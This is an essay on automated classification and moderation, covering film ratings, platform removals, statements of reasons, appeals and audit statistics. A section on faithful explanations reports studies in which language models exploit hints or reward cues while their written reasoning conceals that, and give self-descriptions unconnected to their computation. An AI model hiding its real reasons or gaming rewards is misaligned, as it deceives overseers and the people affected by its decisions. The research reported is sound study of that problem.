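Danielle Citron set out the main objection in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Agencies usually have to publish new rules for comment, and they have to hear people before deciding individual cases. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, often without either safeguard. In her main example, programmers translating Colorado's welfare rules into code got at least 900 of them wrong, in effect changing the law without meaning to, and the system went on to make hundreds of thousands of incorrect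 decisions. Citron would have humans make decisions that depend heavily on discretion, and would require officials who rely on a computer to explain why. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), she and Ryan Calo add that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise, so an agency that hands decisions to software it doesn't understand weakens its claim to that power.

Coglianese and Lehr mainly describe what the law permits and Citron what it fails to prevent, so they disagree less than they seem to. Netflix's tool illustrates both points. No minister had approved its apparent rule about "Predatory Animal Behaviour" as policy and no one had consulted parents about it, yet the tool's ratings had the legal force of board decisions until the board revoked them. But because the rule was explicit, a small audit was enough to expose it.

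## Reasons for a decision

Auditors could spot Netflix's apparent rule about "Predatory Animal Behaviour" only because the tool printed that phrase beside its ratings.

A statement of reasons explains a decision in writing to the person it affects. Suppose the Australian board had rated *Black Panther* MA 15+ instead of M. Disney would have wanted to know whether the waterfall duel or the spear in the villain's chest had led to the higher rating, because it could then trim that scene or argue that the board had misjudged it. A reviewer could watch the same scene and decide whether the reason was sound. Having to write reasons also makes a panellist who vaguely feels that a film is too strong look for the scene that makes it so and the guideline it exceeds, and sometimes the panellist will find that no such scene exists.

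Audiences also say they want reasons. *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (Social Research Centre and Mettlesome, 2026), a government review, surveyed 802 Australian adults and 218 children. Nearly half of the adults said they would be very or extremely likely to trust the system more if a short explanation came with each rating, and almost three quarters of those aged 13 to 17 wanted one. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and a convincing explanation might raise trust whether or not it was true. The review also proposes a public log of the questions and concerns raised in each decision.

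A language model could write a page of reasons for every game that the IARC tool rates. Whether anyone should rely on those reasons depends on what purpose they must serve and how the model produces them.

### What courts expect

In 1941 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, approved a plan to reorganise a utility company. The plan gave managers less for shares they had recently bought than it gave other holders of the same kind of share. The commission said it was applying principles already established by courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) that courts had established no such principle. The commission's lawyers offered a better argument, based on its experience of how much power managers have during a reorganisation. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because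 the commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order.

An appeal court can uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. Courts can't supply a missing reason for an agency in the same way, because the legislature gave the decision to the agency and the judges would be making it themselves. By the same rule, a board that banned a game for rewarding drug use couldn't defend the ban in court by arguing that the game was also too violent.

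Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, complained that the ruling would only make the commission use more words. He was nearly right, because when the case returned in 1947, Justice Murphy's opinion in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* recorded that the commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. The rule therefore makes the responsible body officially adopt a reason that others can hold it to later, but it doesn't guarantee a different outcome.

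The reason must also be adequate. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It said the rule might save few lives because manufacturers planned to fit about 99% of cars with automatic belts, most of which people could easily detach. This was a reason to reject detachable belts, but the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) held the explanation inadequate. An agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made. It fails if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, though a court will accept a somewhat unclear explanation if it can follow the agency's reasoning.

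The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) that a decision must be "transparent, intelligible and justified", and that judges should examine the justification the official gave rather than ask what they would have decided themselves. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies. Officials cancelled his citizenship because they read an exception for the children of foreign government employees as covering him. He won because the official's reasons didn't address the strong arguments against that reading. The court also accepted that fairness does not require reasons for every official decision.

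Australian law is less demanding. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), the High Court found no general duty to give reasons, although a 1977 statute lets people request them for many federal decisions. An approved tool's rating legally counts as the Classification Board's decision. If nobody at the board has looked at the rating, it is unclear who could write honest reasons for it.

### Scores that nobody can check

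A reason may also be useless because nobody can verify it. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a score that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores but kept its method secret, and the district could not recalculate them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that teachers who might lose their jobs over the scores had no meaningful way to check them, and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

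That claim depended on the teachers' constitutional interest in keeping their jobs, and a distributor unhappy with an MA 15+ rating probably has no equivalent interest. But a film-maker who learns only that a secret formula rated the film's violence "strong" faces the same practical problem.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked how the check worked. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received indicated that her credit was good, which contradicted the result it was supposed to explain.

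The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. This right concerns personal data, so it doesn't cover most film ratings. But the suggested method suits them well, because a distributor would learn a lot from being told that its film would have been M without the second sex scene.

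### Platforms' statements of reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' posts to give "clear and specific" reasons when they remove or restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. They must set out the facts they relied on, the law or term concerned, and why the post broke it. They must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to contest the decision. All but the smallest platforms send a copy of these reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

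*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) covers 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 41 a second, so people can't have written most of them individually. The paper found that platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure and that a notable share of the records was inconsistent, X's most of all. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covers 131 million statements from November 2023, nearly all of which cited a platform's own terms rather than a law.

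Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. The larger weakness is that the database doesn't include the posts. A researcher can see that a platform removed something as hate speech but not what it removed. Researchers can use the database to find missing or contradictory fields, but not to check whether a reason fits the post. Only the user and the platform can judge that, and the user may know nothing about how the platform interprets its rules.

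### Three explanations compared

The Australian Classification Board released five decision reports from September 2025 under freedom of information law. Each records a unanimous ban by two panellists, and the visible text is nearly identical across all five. The reports quote the legal test and the guideline on real violence, but most of the text about the particular video is blacked out.

In the released copy of the report on the Charlie Kirk video, only one specific sentence remains. It mentions a real fatal shooting at a public event and calls the depictions "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive". That phrase, including the "or", comes from the guideline, so a reader can't tell which of the three the panel meant. The Review Board later split on this point. The missing passages may well explain it, and the report on *Black Panther* shows that board members can explain a rating scene by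 scene. But anyone outside the case who relied on the released copy would learn little about the panel's reasons.

A rating tool's only published explanation for a decision is its consumer advice. For the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, Netflix's tool listed six kinds of content, each labelled "Strong". The board replaced this with "Strong themes, sexual violence, violence, drug use and coarse language". According to Australian Classification, the board dropped "sex scenes" because they were not strong, contrary to the tool's label. Neither version identifies a specific scene or episode.

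Courts have rarely considered a language model's explanations, so the third example comes from a dispute over grants. In March 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) were looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship. One of them pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), he was rechecking grants that the agency's staff had marked as unrelated to such subjects.

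One project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the description accurately in a sentence, and added "#DEI". Nothing in the sentence connects plastics to diversity, equity or inclusion. It is also nearly 180 characters long, although the prompt set a limit of 120.

| | Board's report on the Kirk video | Tool's advice for *13 Reasons Why* | ChatGPT's answer on plastics |
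|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | quotes the law and guideline | gives none | gives none, and the official had not defined "DEI" |
| Facts | a fatal shooting at a public event, with other details blacked out | six kinds of content | the industry's influence on city officials |
| Link from facts to result | repeats the guideline's wording | fixed rules, not shown to the viewer | a hashtag |

This example is a poor test of what a language model can do. The official supplied no policy and only a brief description, and he asked for a single line. A current model given the Australian guidelines and a full film would almost certainly write something much closer to the *Black Panther* report. The example is better evidence of what happens when officials use a model's reasons without checking them. The agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants. CBS News reported that the judge found the cancellations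 unconstitutional and without statutory authority. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

Even the bad reasons were useful to the people challenging the decisions. If the plastics project had been marked only "Yes", a reader might have wondered what the answer was based on. The sentence after it showed that nothing in the project supported the answer.

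### Whether the explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation describes what produced the decision. An explanation can be sensible, well written and even correct about the film without being faithful. For example, a model might rate a film MA 15+ because the distributor's form proposed that rating, and then write two good paragraphs about knife wounds. The paragraphs might justify the rating, but they leave out the model's reason for choosing it.

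The prompt in the grants case told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain. A language model writes its text in order, so unless ChatGPT had reasoned privately first, the explanation came too late to affect the answer. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard write their reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can influence it. Experiments show that this written reasoning may still leave out a factor that decided the verdict.

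In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made the models switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more honest one.

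In another part of the study, researchers trained a model in six artificial settings where following an irrelevant cue earned the maximum score. The model learned to exploit the cue on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A classifier trained to match a board's past ratings might likewise learn to rely on a studio's logo or the language spoken in a film, while still citing violence as the reason for its rating.

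*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints. It used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered "Yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a preference for "Yes" had determined their answers. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

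The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't conflict, because they measure different things. A model may rarely contradict itself on ordinary questions and still conceal its use of a planted hint. Hints also exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. METR, which tests AI systems, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models' reasoning nearly always revealed a hint when using it required complicated work. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

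The worry with age ratings is that a classifier can give one without working it out, simply by copying a proposed rating from a form or by recognising a famous film and reproducing its official rating.

Asking the model afterwards to explain its decision doesn't solve this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. It had learned both how to add and how people describe adding, but its description didn't come from observing its own calculation.

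### The comparison with people

People can also give inaccurate reasons for their decisions. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most 26% of these switches. When they missed a switch, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had not chosen, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

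A panellist who writes about knife wounds may therefore be mistaken about why they decided as they did. They may have been tired, or influenced by a colleague who spoke first. Courts mostly don't inquire into such influences. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that a minister should not have had to testify about how he reached a decision, and compared such questioning to questioning a judge. The Court went further in the second *Chenery* decision, upholding an order that the commission had justified with new reasons after losing with the old ones. If courts judge the stated reason rather than the thinking behind it, a model's good reason should arguably count as much as a person's.

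That reply is right about ordinary cases. A distributor who wants to know whether *Sinners* belongs at MA 15+ can check the argument about its three sex scenes against the film, whoever or whatever wrote the argument. But courts sometimes consider whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that this could have been a lawful reason, but sent the decision back because the record showed that the reason was contrived. Under *Vavilov*, courts must also work out the decision-maker's reasoning process, which they can't do from an essay unconnected with that process.

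Lawyers can sometimes question the people involved in a decision. In the grants case, they questioned the official who had used ChatGPT and learned that nobody had given ChatGPT a definition of "DEI". He also testified that he had wanted the model to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, so he had been asking for arguments on only one side. None of this appeared in ChatGPT's reasons. A lawyer could question the model too, but its answers would be new text with the same weaknesses as its first explanation, and it could not be penalized for lying.

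Before a decision, board members also face questions from colleagues who have watched the same film. This questioning is probably a better safeguard than a court hearing, because it happens in every case and can still change the result. An operator could imitate it by having a second model challenge the first, though two copies of one model may miss the same things.

Boards and language models differ less in whether their reasons bind later decisions. A panellist who excused bloodless violence in one superhero film will find it awkward to condemn it in the next, and the distributor can quote the earlier report. But this pressure is often weak, as the Australian Review Board's reversal over unedited footage showed. A language model normally starts each case with no memory of its earlier reasons, so it is under no such pressure. The operator can store those reasons and supply them as precedents,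 which could make the model more consistent than a board that ignores its own. However, the commitment to follow precedent would then be the operator's, and the operator could drop it.

An operator might instead let the model draft the reasons and make a person responsible for them. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* gives grounds for caution. In the study, 450 people reported illegal posts and explained in their own words which law each one broke. Some worked unaided, while others saw one legal category recommended by an AI, with a short rationale. The recommendation did not improve people's explanations and sometimes made them worse. A third group saw arguments for and against several categories. When the AI was wrong, this group chose the correct law more often than people who saw a single recommendation. The participants were ordinary users rather than trained officers, but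 a board that wants a model's drafts should probably request the case for M and the case for MA 15+ rather than a finished report.

Software has one advantage over a board here, because an operator can test its reasons by experiment. Suppose a model rates a film MA 15+ in nine runs out of ten and gives a stabbing as the reason. The operator removes the stabbing and runs the model ten more times. If the film now gets MA 15+ only twice, the stabbing did affect the rating, and the distributor has the kind of explanation that the EU court suggested. If the film still gets MA 15+ nine times, either the stated reason is false or another scene is strong enough to produce the rating by itself. To find out which, the operator has to remove that other scene as well. A panel can't run this test on itself, because members who have seen the stabbing can't rate the film as though they hadn't.

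## Appeal and correction

The reasons for a decision matter most to someone who can use them to get it changed. In the early 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state censorship board before showing them. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that a state could require advance approval only with safeguards against the censor's mistakes. Two of the justices wanted to forbid film censorship entirely.

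Maryland's law failed because, after a refusal, the exhibitor had to start a court case and persuade the judges, and nobody could show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that shows how long an appeal took, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Few people had a reason to appeal, since a cinema had little at stake in any one film and a distributor could show it in most other states without difficulty. The Court reasoned that if an appeal is too burdensome to bring, the censor's decision is final in practice.

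### What *Freedman* would demand of an automated block

The ruling limits only American governments, so private companies such as Meta can remove posts without following it. The ruling's three safeguards are still a good test of any system that blocks material before a court has considered it.

The censor must prove that the film is outside the constitution's protection. By the same standard, the operator of an automated classifier would have to show which words in a blocked post break which rule, and restore the post if the arguments were evenly balanced. A score above the threshold would not be enough, because even if the scores are well calibrated, one in four posts with a score of 0.75 breaks no rule. An appeal form that only requires users to explain why the decision was wrong puts the burden of proof on them, when it should be on the operator.

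The censor must also license the film or go to court itself within a short, fixed period, and any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible. In 1968 the US Supreme Court rejected a Chicago procedure that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. A classifier decides in a fraction of a second, so it would easily meet a deadline for the first decision. The harder requirement is that the censor, rather than the exhibitor, has to go to court. For software, this would mean that a block would expire unless the operator got somebody independent to confirm it.

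Whether that is practical depends on the volume. If a platform removes a million posts and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, confirming them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. A large company could afford that if it removed a million posts a year, but probably not if it removed a million a week. Reviewing every decision would be much easier for a classification board. The IARC tool refused classification to 605 games in 2024–25, according to the Australian Classification Board. If each took an hour to check, one person could review them all in about four months.

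The remaining safeguard is a prompt final ruling by a court. The justices offered New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. It provided a hearing within a day of the two sides setting out their cases and a decision within two days of the hearing's end. The justices insisted on a judge because "the censor's business is to censor", so a censor may be less sensitive to free expression than a judge. By that standard, it isn't enough for the company that removed a post to review its own decision, whether a person or a model does the review.

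Maryland kept its board but changed the law. According to a later US Supreme Court opinion, the new version put the burden of proof on the board throughout and provided for a prompt court ruling after a refusal. The justice who wrote the opinion still objected that the cost and delay of challenging the censor would discourage people from trying.

### Who can appeal against a board

Australia's Review Board gives the broadest right of appeal among the film boards considered here. Under the Australian Government's 2017 compilation of the Classification Act, the minister, the original applicant, the publisher and any "person aggrieved" by a decision may ask for a review. The minister can apply at any time, but everyone else normally has 30 days. At least three members review the work afresh, so the applicant doesn't have to show that the first panel made an error.

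The main obstacle is the price of a review, which is A$10,000 according to the Australian Government's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*. The government set the fee below the full cost of A$17,836 to preserve access to justice, but kept it high enough to discourage vexatious applications. The fee will also discourage serious applications, because although Disney would hardly notice it, it could be more than the case is worth to a small game developer or a parents' group. The Supreme Court had the same concern about Maryland.

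Few people use the procedure. The Review Board completed only two reviews in 2024–25, and the government budgeted A$35,672 for 2025–26, exactly enough for two more at full cost. X Corp alone applied for four that year, all about videos of real killings.

According to Australian Classification, a review may take up to 20 days, or 40 in some cases, plus the time needed to arrange a meeting. The ban on the 19-second Charlie Kirk video lasted 85 days before the Review Board lifted it, though X Corp had 30 of those days to apply. A delay of a few weeks may not matter much for a disc, but most of the public debate about a news event may be over by then.

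The Act gives campaigners and researchers an automatic right to apply if they were working on the contentious subject before the decision, but only for films and games rated MA 15+ or higher and for restricted or banned publications. A group that thinks a PG film should be M therefore has to show in some other way that it is aggrieved by the decision.

Britain's Video Appeals Committee hears appeals only from companies that think a decision on their own video was too strict. They have 42 days to appeal, according to the BBFC's *Terms and conditions*. The Home Secretary said in a written answer in Hansard (*HC Deb 02 July 1999 vol 334 c310W*) that the BBFC chose the committee's members but that the committee was independent. He added that the committee had no statutory authority, though the BBFC's practice was to accept its decisions. The BBFC later departed from that practice over *Manhunt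 2*, taking the dispute to the High Court before giving way.

*Censorship's Lack Of Appeal* (2022), a post on the blog Desperate Living, counts only 18 appeals to the committee since 1985. The blog is hostile to the BBFC and the count is unofficial. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that distributors were satisfied, because cutting a few seconds from a film may be cheaper than appealing.

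In the United States, a distributor can appeal a CARA rating to a board drawn largely from the film industry. The board can change the rating only by a two-thirds vote and only if it finds the original clearly erroneous, so CARA's raters get much more deference than Australia's. In the system's first 50 years, to 2018, distributors appealed about 1.4% of ratings and got about 0.6% changed, so roughly four in ten appeals succeeded.

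The British and American procedures correct only ratings that are too high. Parents can't appeal against a rating that is too low, so a board that wanted to avoid being overruled could become more lenient.

The Oversight Board accepts appeals from people whose posts Meta removed and from people who wanted a post removed, after they have gone through Meta's own process. Between October 2020 and the end of 2021, it received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, about one for every 50,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in 14 of them. The Board chooses cases that raise important questions, so it can change how Meta interprets a rule, but it can't provide a remedy for most users. In *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, Chu counts this lack of redress among the Board's main weaknesses.

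### Revoking a tool's rating

An Australian rating tool's decision legally counts as the Classification Board's, so anyone entitled to a review of a board decision can also ask the Review Board to review a tool's rating. The cheaper remedy is to have the Classification Board revoke the rating. Under the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2015), only the federal minister, a state or territory minister, or the publisher can formally apply for revocation, and they must do so within two years. Anyone else can complain to the board and ask it to act on its own initiative, but the board doesn't have to.

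During consultation, somebody proposed letting any aggrieved person apply. The government refused, saying that aggrieved people can already go to the Review Board. It also wanted to keep out vexatious applicants and people with no genuine interest in the rating.

That answer isn't persuasive for cheap games. Suppose a parent finds gory scenes in a free phone game that the IARC tool rated G. The publisher has no reason to ask for a higher rating. The parent can complain and hope that the board investigates, or spend A$10,000 and argue that they are aggrieved by the rating. The government expected ministers and publishers to rely on the public to notice contentious ratings.

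This gap matters because the IARC tool seems to err mostly by giving ratings that are too low, and a developer who benefits from such an error will rarely report it. Even a cheap, quick right of appeal for developers would leave most of these errors uncorrected.

The rules differ for ratings made by people. A request for the board to revoke an accredited classifier's decision must be made within three months. The board tells the applicant its decision, and an applicant who is still dissatisfied may be able to go to the Review Board, according to Australian Classification's *Application to revoke a decision made by an accredited person*. Only the Review Board can change the television broadcasters' ratings that streaming services reuse, and it reviewed none of the 1,299 that services reported in 2024–25.

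Revocation has a large advantage over appeal because it lets the board look for the cause of a mistake. A distributor's successful appeal against a rating based on "Predatory Animal Behaviour" gets one nature documentary a better rating, while persuading Netflix to change the rule does so for every later documentary. Changing rules also costs little. For 2025–26, the government budgeted about A$15,000 for updating the tools' logic and about A$395,000 for checking their decisions. But a new rule doesn't change existing ratings, so the board has to find the older titles that the faulty rule affected.

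### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

European law gives social media users much broader rights of appeal than film distributors have in Britain or the United States. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must let people complain about a moderation decision, free of charge, for at least six months. The right also covers people who reported a post that the platform then left up, so complaints can challenge lenient decisions as well as strict ones. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds.

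Platforms can't decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. A model may still sort complaints, find similar cases or draft an answer. The Act is open to interpretation on how closely staff must review the decisions, but it would be hard to describe one employee approving 500 machine-written refusals an hour as supervision.

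Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't normally have to pay the platform's costs. These rules remove the cost that deterred Maryland's exhibitors. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. The platform doesn't have to obey the decision, but users can still go to court, where a ruling would bind the platform.

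Users choose which certified body to approach and platforms pay most of the cost, so a body could attract more business by ruling for users more often. Certification requires independence and expertise, which should limit this bias. According to Chu, the bodies apply national law and the platform's own policies. She recommends that they adopt a uniform framework, since otherwise two bodies might reach opposite decisions on the same post.

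User success rates at dispute bodies can include cases the user won by default. Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's media regulator certified, finds for the user if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Suppose a body decides 1,000 disputes. It sees the post in 400 of them and finds for the user in 160. In the other 600, the platform sends nothing, so the user wins automatically. The body can truthfully report that users won 76% of disputes, although they won only 40% of those decided on the merits. The defaults are evidence of the platform's failure to cooperate rather than bad moderation. It would also be useful to know the share of winning users whose posts the platform restored.

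### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Even a success rate based only on merits can be far from the platform's error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose software removes 1,000,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal against 2% of all removals, which makes 20,000 appeals, and the reviewers always reach the right answer. The overturn rate then depends on how much likelier the wrongly treated users are to appeal:

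| Share of wrongly treated users who appeal | Wrong removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Overturn rate | Wrong removals never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% | 49,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25% | 45,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 40,000 |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. The overturn rate equals the error rate only in the first, where wrongly treated users are no likelier to appeal than anyone else. In general,

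overturn rate = error rate × (appeal rate among wrongly treated users / overall appeal rate)

A platform knows its overturn rate and its overall appeal rate, but it can't tell how many wrongly treated users did not appeal, so it can calculate only a minimum error rate. In the middle row, 5,000 successful appeals out of a million removals give a minimum of 0.5%, which is a tenth of the true rate.

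The same problem affects Maryland's record. The Supreme Court noted, citing three cases, that the state's highest court had reversed the censors in every reported case. Those cases are good evidence that the board sometimes banned lawful films, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did so.

A platform can also lower its overturn rate without improving its original decisions. If it makes appeals easier, more people with weak cases will probably apply and the rate will fall. The rate will also fall if the platform restores the most obvious mistakes before the formal appeal begins, although this leaves users better off.

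### How large an audit needs to be

A random audit avoids the problem because the operator, not the user, chooses which decisions to examine. The number of decisions it needs is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For an error rate near 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825. Reviewers would find about 91 mistakes in a sample of that size. They could therefore estimate the error rate with less than a tenth of the work needed to decide the 20,000 appeals.

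Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many decisions, about 7,300. The size of the platform hardly matters, so a sample that works for a million removals would also work for a hundred million. But a classifier can work well in English and badly in Tamil, which an overall average would not show. A separate estimate for each of ten languages, with the same one-point margin, would take about 18,250 decisions in total.

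Reviewers' own mistakes can substantially distort an audit's estimate of the error rate. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of wrong removals but also judge 3% of correct ones to be wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, they would report 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.4%. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Having two people judge each post separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would help more.

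Australia already does enough checks for a good audit of the IARC tool. The board's delegates checked 4,537 of the tool's ratings in 2024–25, most or all of them chosen by risk. If they had chosen 1,825 of those at random, they could have estimated the tool's error rate to within about 2.3 points, whatever it was. The government has budgeted A$107,912 for the delegates' checks in 2025–26, or about A$24 each if the number stays the same, so 1,825 random checks would cost around A$43,000. But delegates would then examine fewer suspicious games and probably correct fewer mistakes.

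An audit also can't replace appeals. It would accurately put the number of wrong removals at 50,000 but correct only the 91 or so in the sample. A user may know something an auditor doesn't, such as that a removed video is a joke between friends.

### What appeals do for users

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested whether people accept automated social media moderation decisions more readily when they can contest them. The online experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved people's perceptions of how fair, accountable or trustworthy the decision was, or of how much control they had.

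The result suggests that companies shouldn't expect an appeal button to make users see them more favorably. This doesn't weaken the case for appeals, whose main purpose is to correct mistakes. A person who gets a wrongly suspended account back benefits even if they still think the system is unfair. The participants' written appeals also suggest why the button didn't help. Many people disputed the particular decision but also objected to the purpose of the moderation, the use of automation, or the platform's inconsistency, and restoring one post wouldn't resolve those complaints.

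Appeals also take up moderators' time. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator looks at their appeal. The researchers tested it for four months in a community of more than 29 million users, assigning appeals at random to the new process or the usual one. Many users gave up when they saw the questions. Moderators had to read only 30% of the appeals in the new process and less than 10% of the abusive ones, but they granted about as many as in the usual one.

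A few questions therefore seem to discourage weak appeals while burdening strong ones much less than a A$10,000 fee would. But equal totals don't prove that the same people would have succeeded under both systems. Someone who writes poorly in English may abandon the questionnaire despite having a good case, while a more fluent user with a similar case completes it.

### Appeal to a second model

A platform could answer appeals almost instantly by giving them to another language model. Article 20 would prevent that model from making the final decision in Europe. Elsewhere, it is unclear whether review by a model would serve the purpose of an appeal.

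The number of wrong removals a second model reverses depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the middle row of the table, 5,000 of the 20,000 appeals concern wrong removals. A second model that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the first model's, would restore 4,500 of those posts. If it repeated the first model's mistake on 80% of them, it would restore only 1,000. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on the same labels, may be closer to the second case. An operator can measure how often the second model repeats the first model's mistakes by running it on a random sample of removals that people have already judged to be wrong.

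A human reviewer isn't necessarily independent either. One who sees the first label may approve it, as the radiologists did when the computer's suggestion was wrong. The platform should therefore hide the original label and score from the person or model reviewing the appeal, but show them the user's explanation, which is often the only new evidence.

The best use of a second model is probably to let it grant appeals but not refuse them. In the example, the more independent model would restore 6,000 posts at once, 4,500 of them rightly and 1,500 wrongly. People would decide the other 14,000 appeals, including those against the 500 wrongful removals the model missed. At ten minutes per appeal, this would save 1,000 hours of work, and most users who appealed wrongful removals would get their posts back while people might still want to read them. The 1,500 mistakes are tolerable if the posts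 are merely rude, but not if they contain instructions for making a weapon. For posts of that kind, an operator should have people decide every appeal.

Even a perfectly accurate second model would still apply the policy it was given. Australia's Review Board settled what the rule meant for *Disco Elysium* when it decided that the game's drug use was not a reward, and the US Supreme Court struck down the procedure itself in *Freedman*. Many participants in the 2020 experiment wanted to challenge the rules or the use of automation, and only someone with the authority to change those things can answer such challenges.

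## What makes a classifier or a board legitimate

An authority has normative legitimacy if it is justified in making decisions, and perceived legitimacy if the people subject to it accept it. People who object to moderation itself are questioning whether the platform has the authority to moderate, and a correct decision on one post doesn't establish that it does.

Perceived and normative legitimacy can exist without each other. Suppose a film board secretly takes money from studios in return for lower ratings. Parents don't know this and still trust the board, so it keeps its perceived legitimacy after losing its normative legitimacy. A second board takes no money, follows its statute and hears appeals fairly, but a false rumour convinces most parents that it is corrupt. It is still justified in deciding, though hardly anyone accepts it, and a survey would show that parents trust the corrupt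 board more.

Surveys can therefore show whose classifications people accept, but not who ought to decide. Acceptance still matters in practice, because parents who reject a board will probably ignore its advice.

### An experiment with four deciders

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 US Facebook users to judge decisions on real posts. The researchers collected 58 posts that might break rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, and kept nine, mostly those that had divided opinion most in an earlier survey. Each participant saw four of these posts. For each one, they said whether it should stay up, then read that a particular decider had removed it or left it up. The outcome was random, and each participant saw one decision from each of the four deciders.

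Two sentences described each decision-maker. The contractor was a Facebook employee trained in a workshop, and the algorithm was software that Facebook's engineers had trained on examples of forbidden posts. The jury was made up of six randomly selected users, and the panel was made up of six experts in moderation and human rights. Each group had discussed the post by video and decided unanimously.

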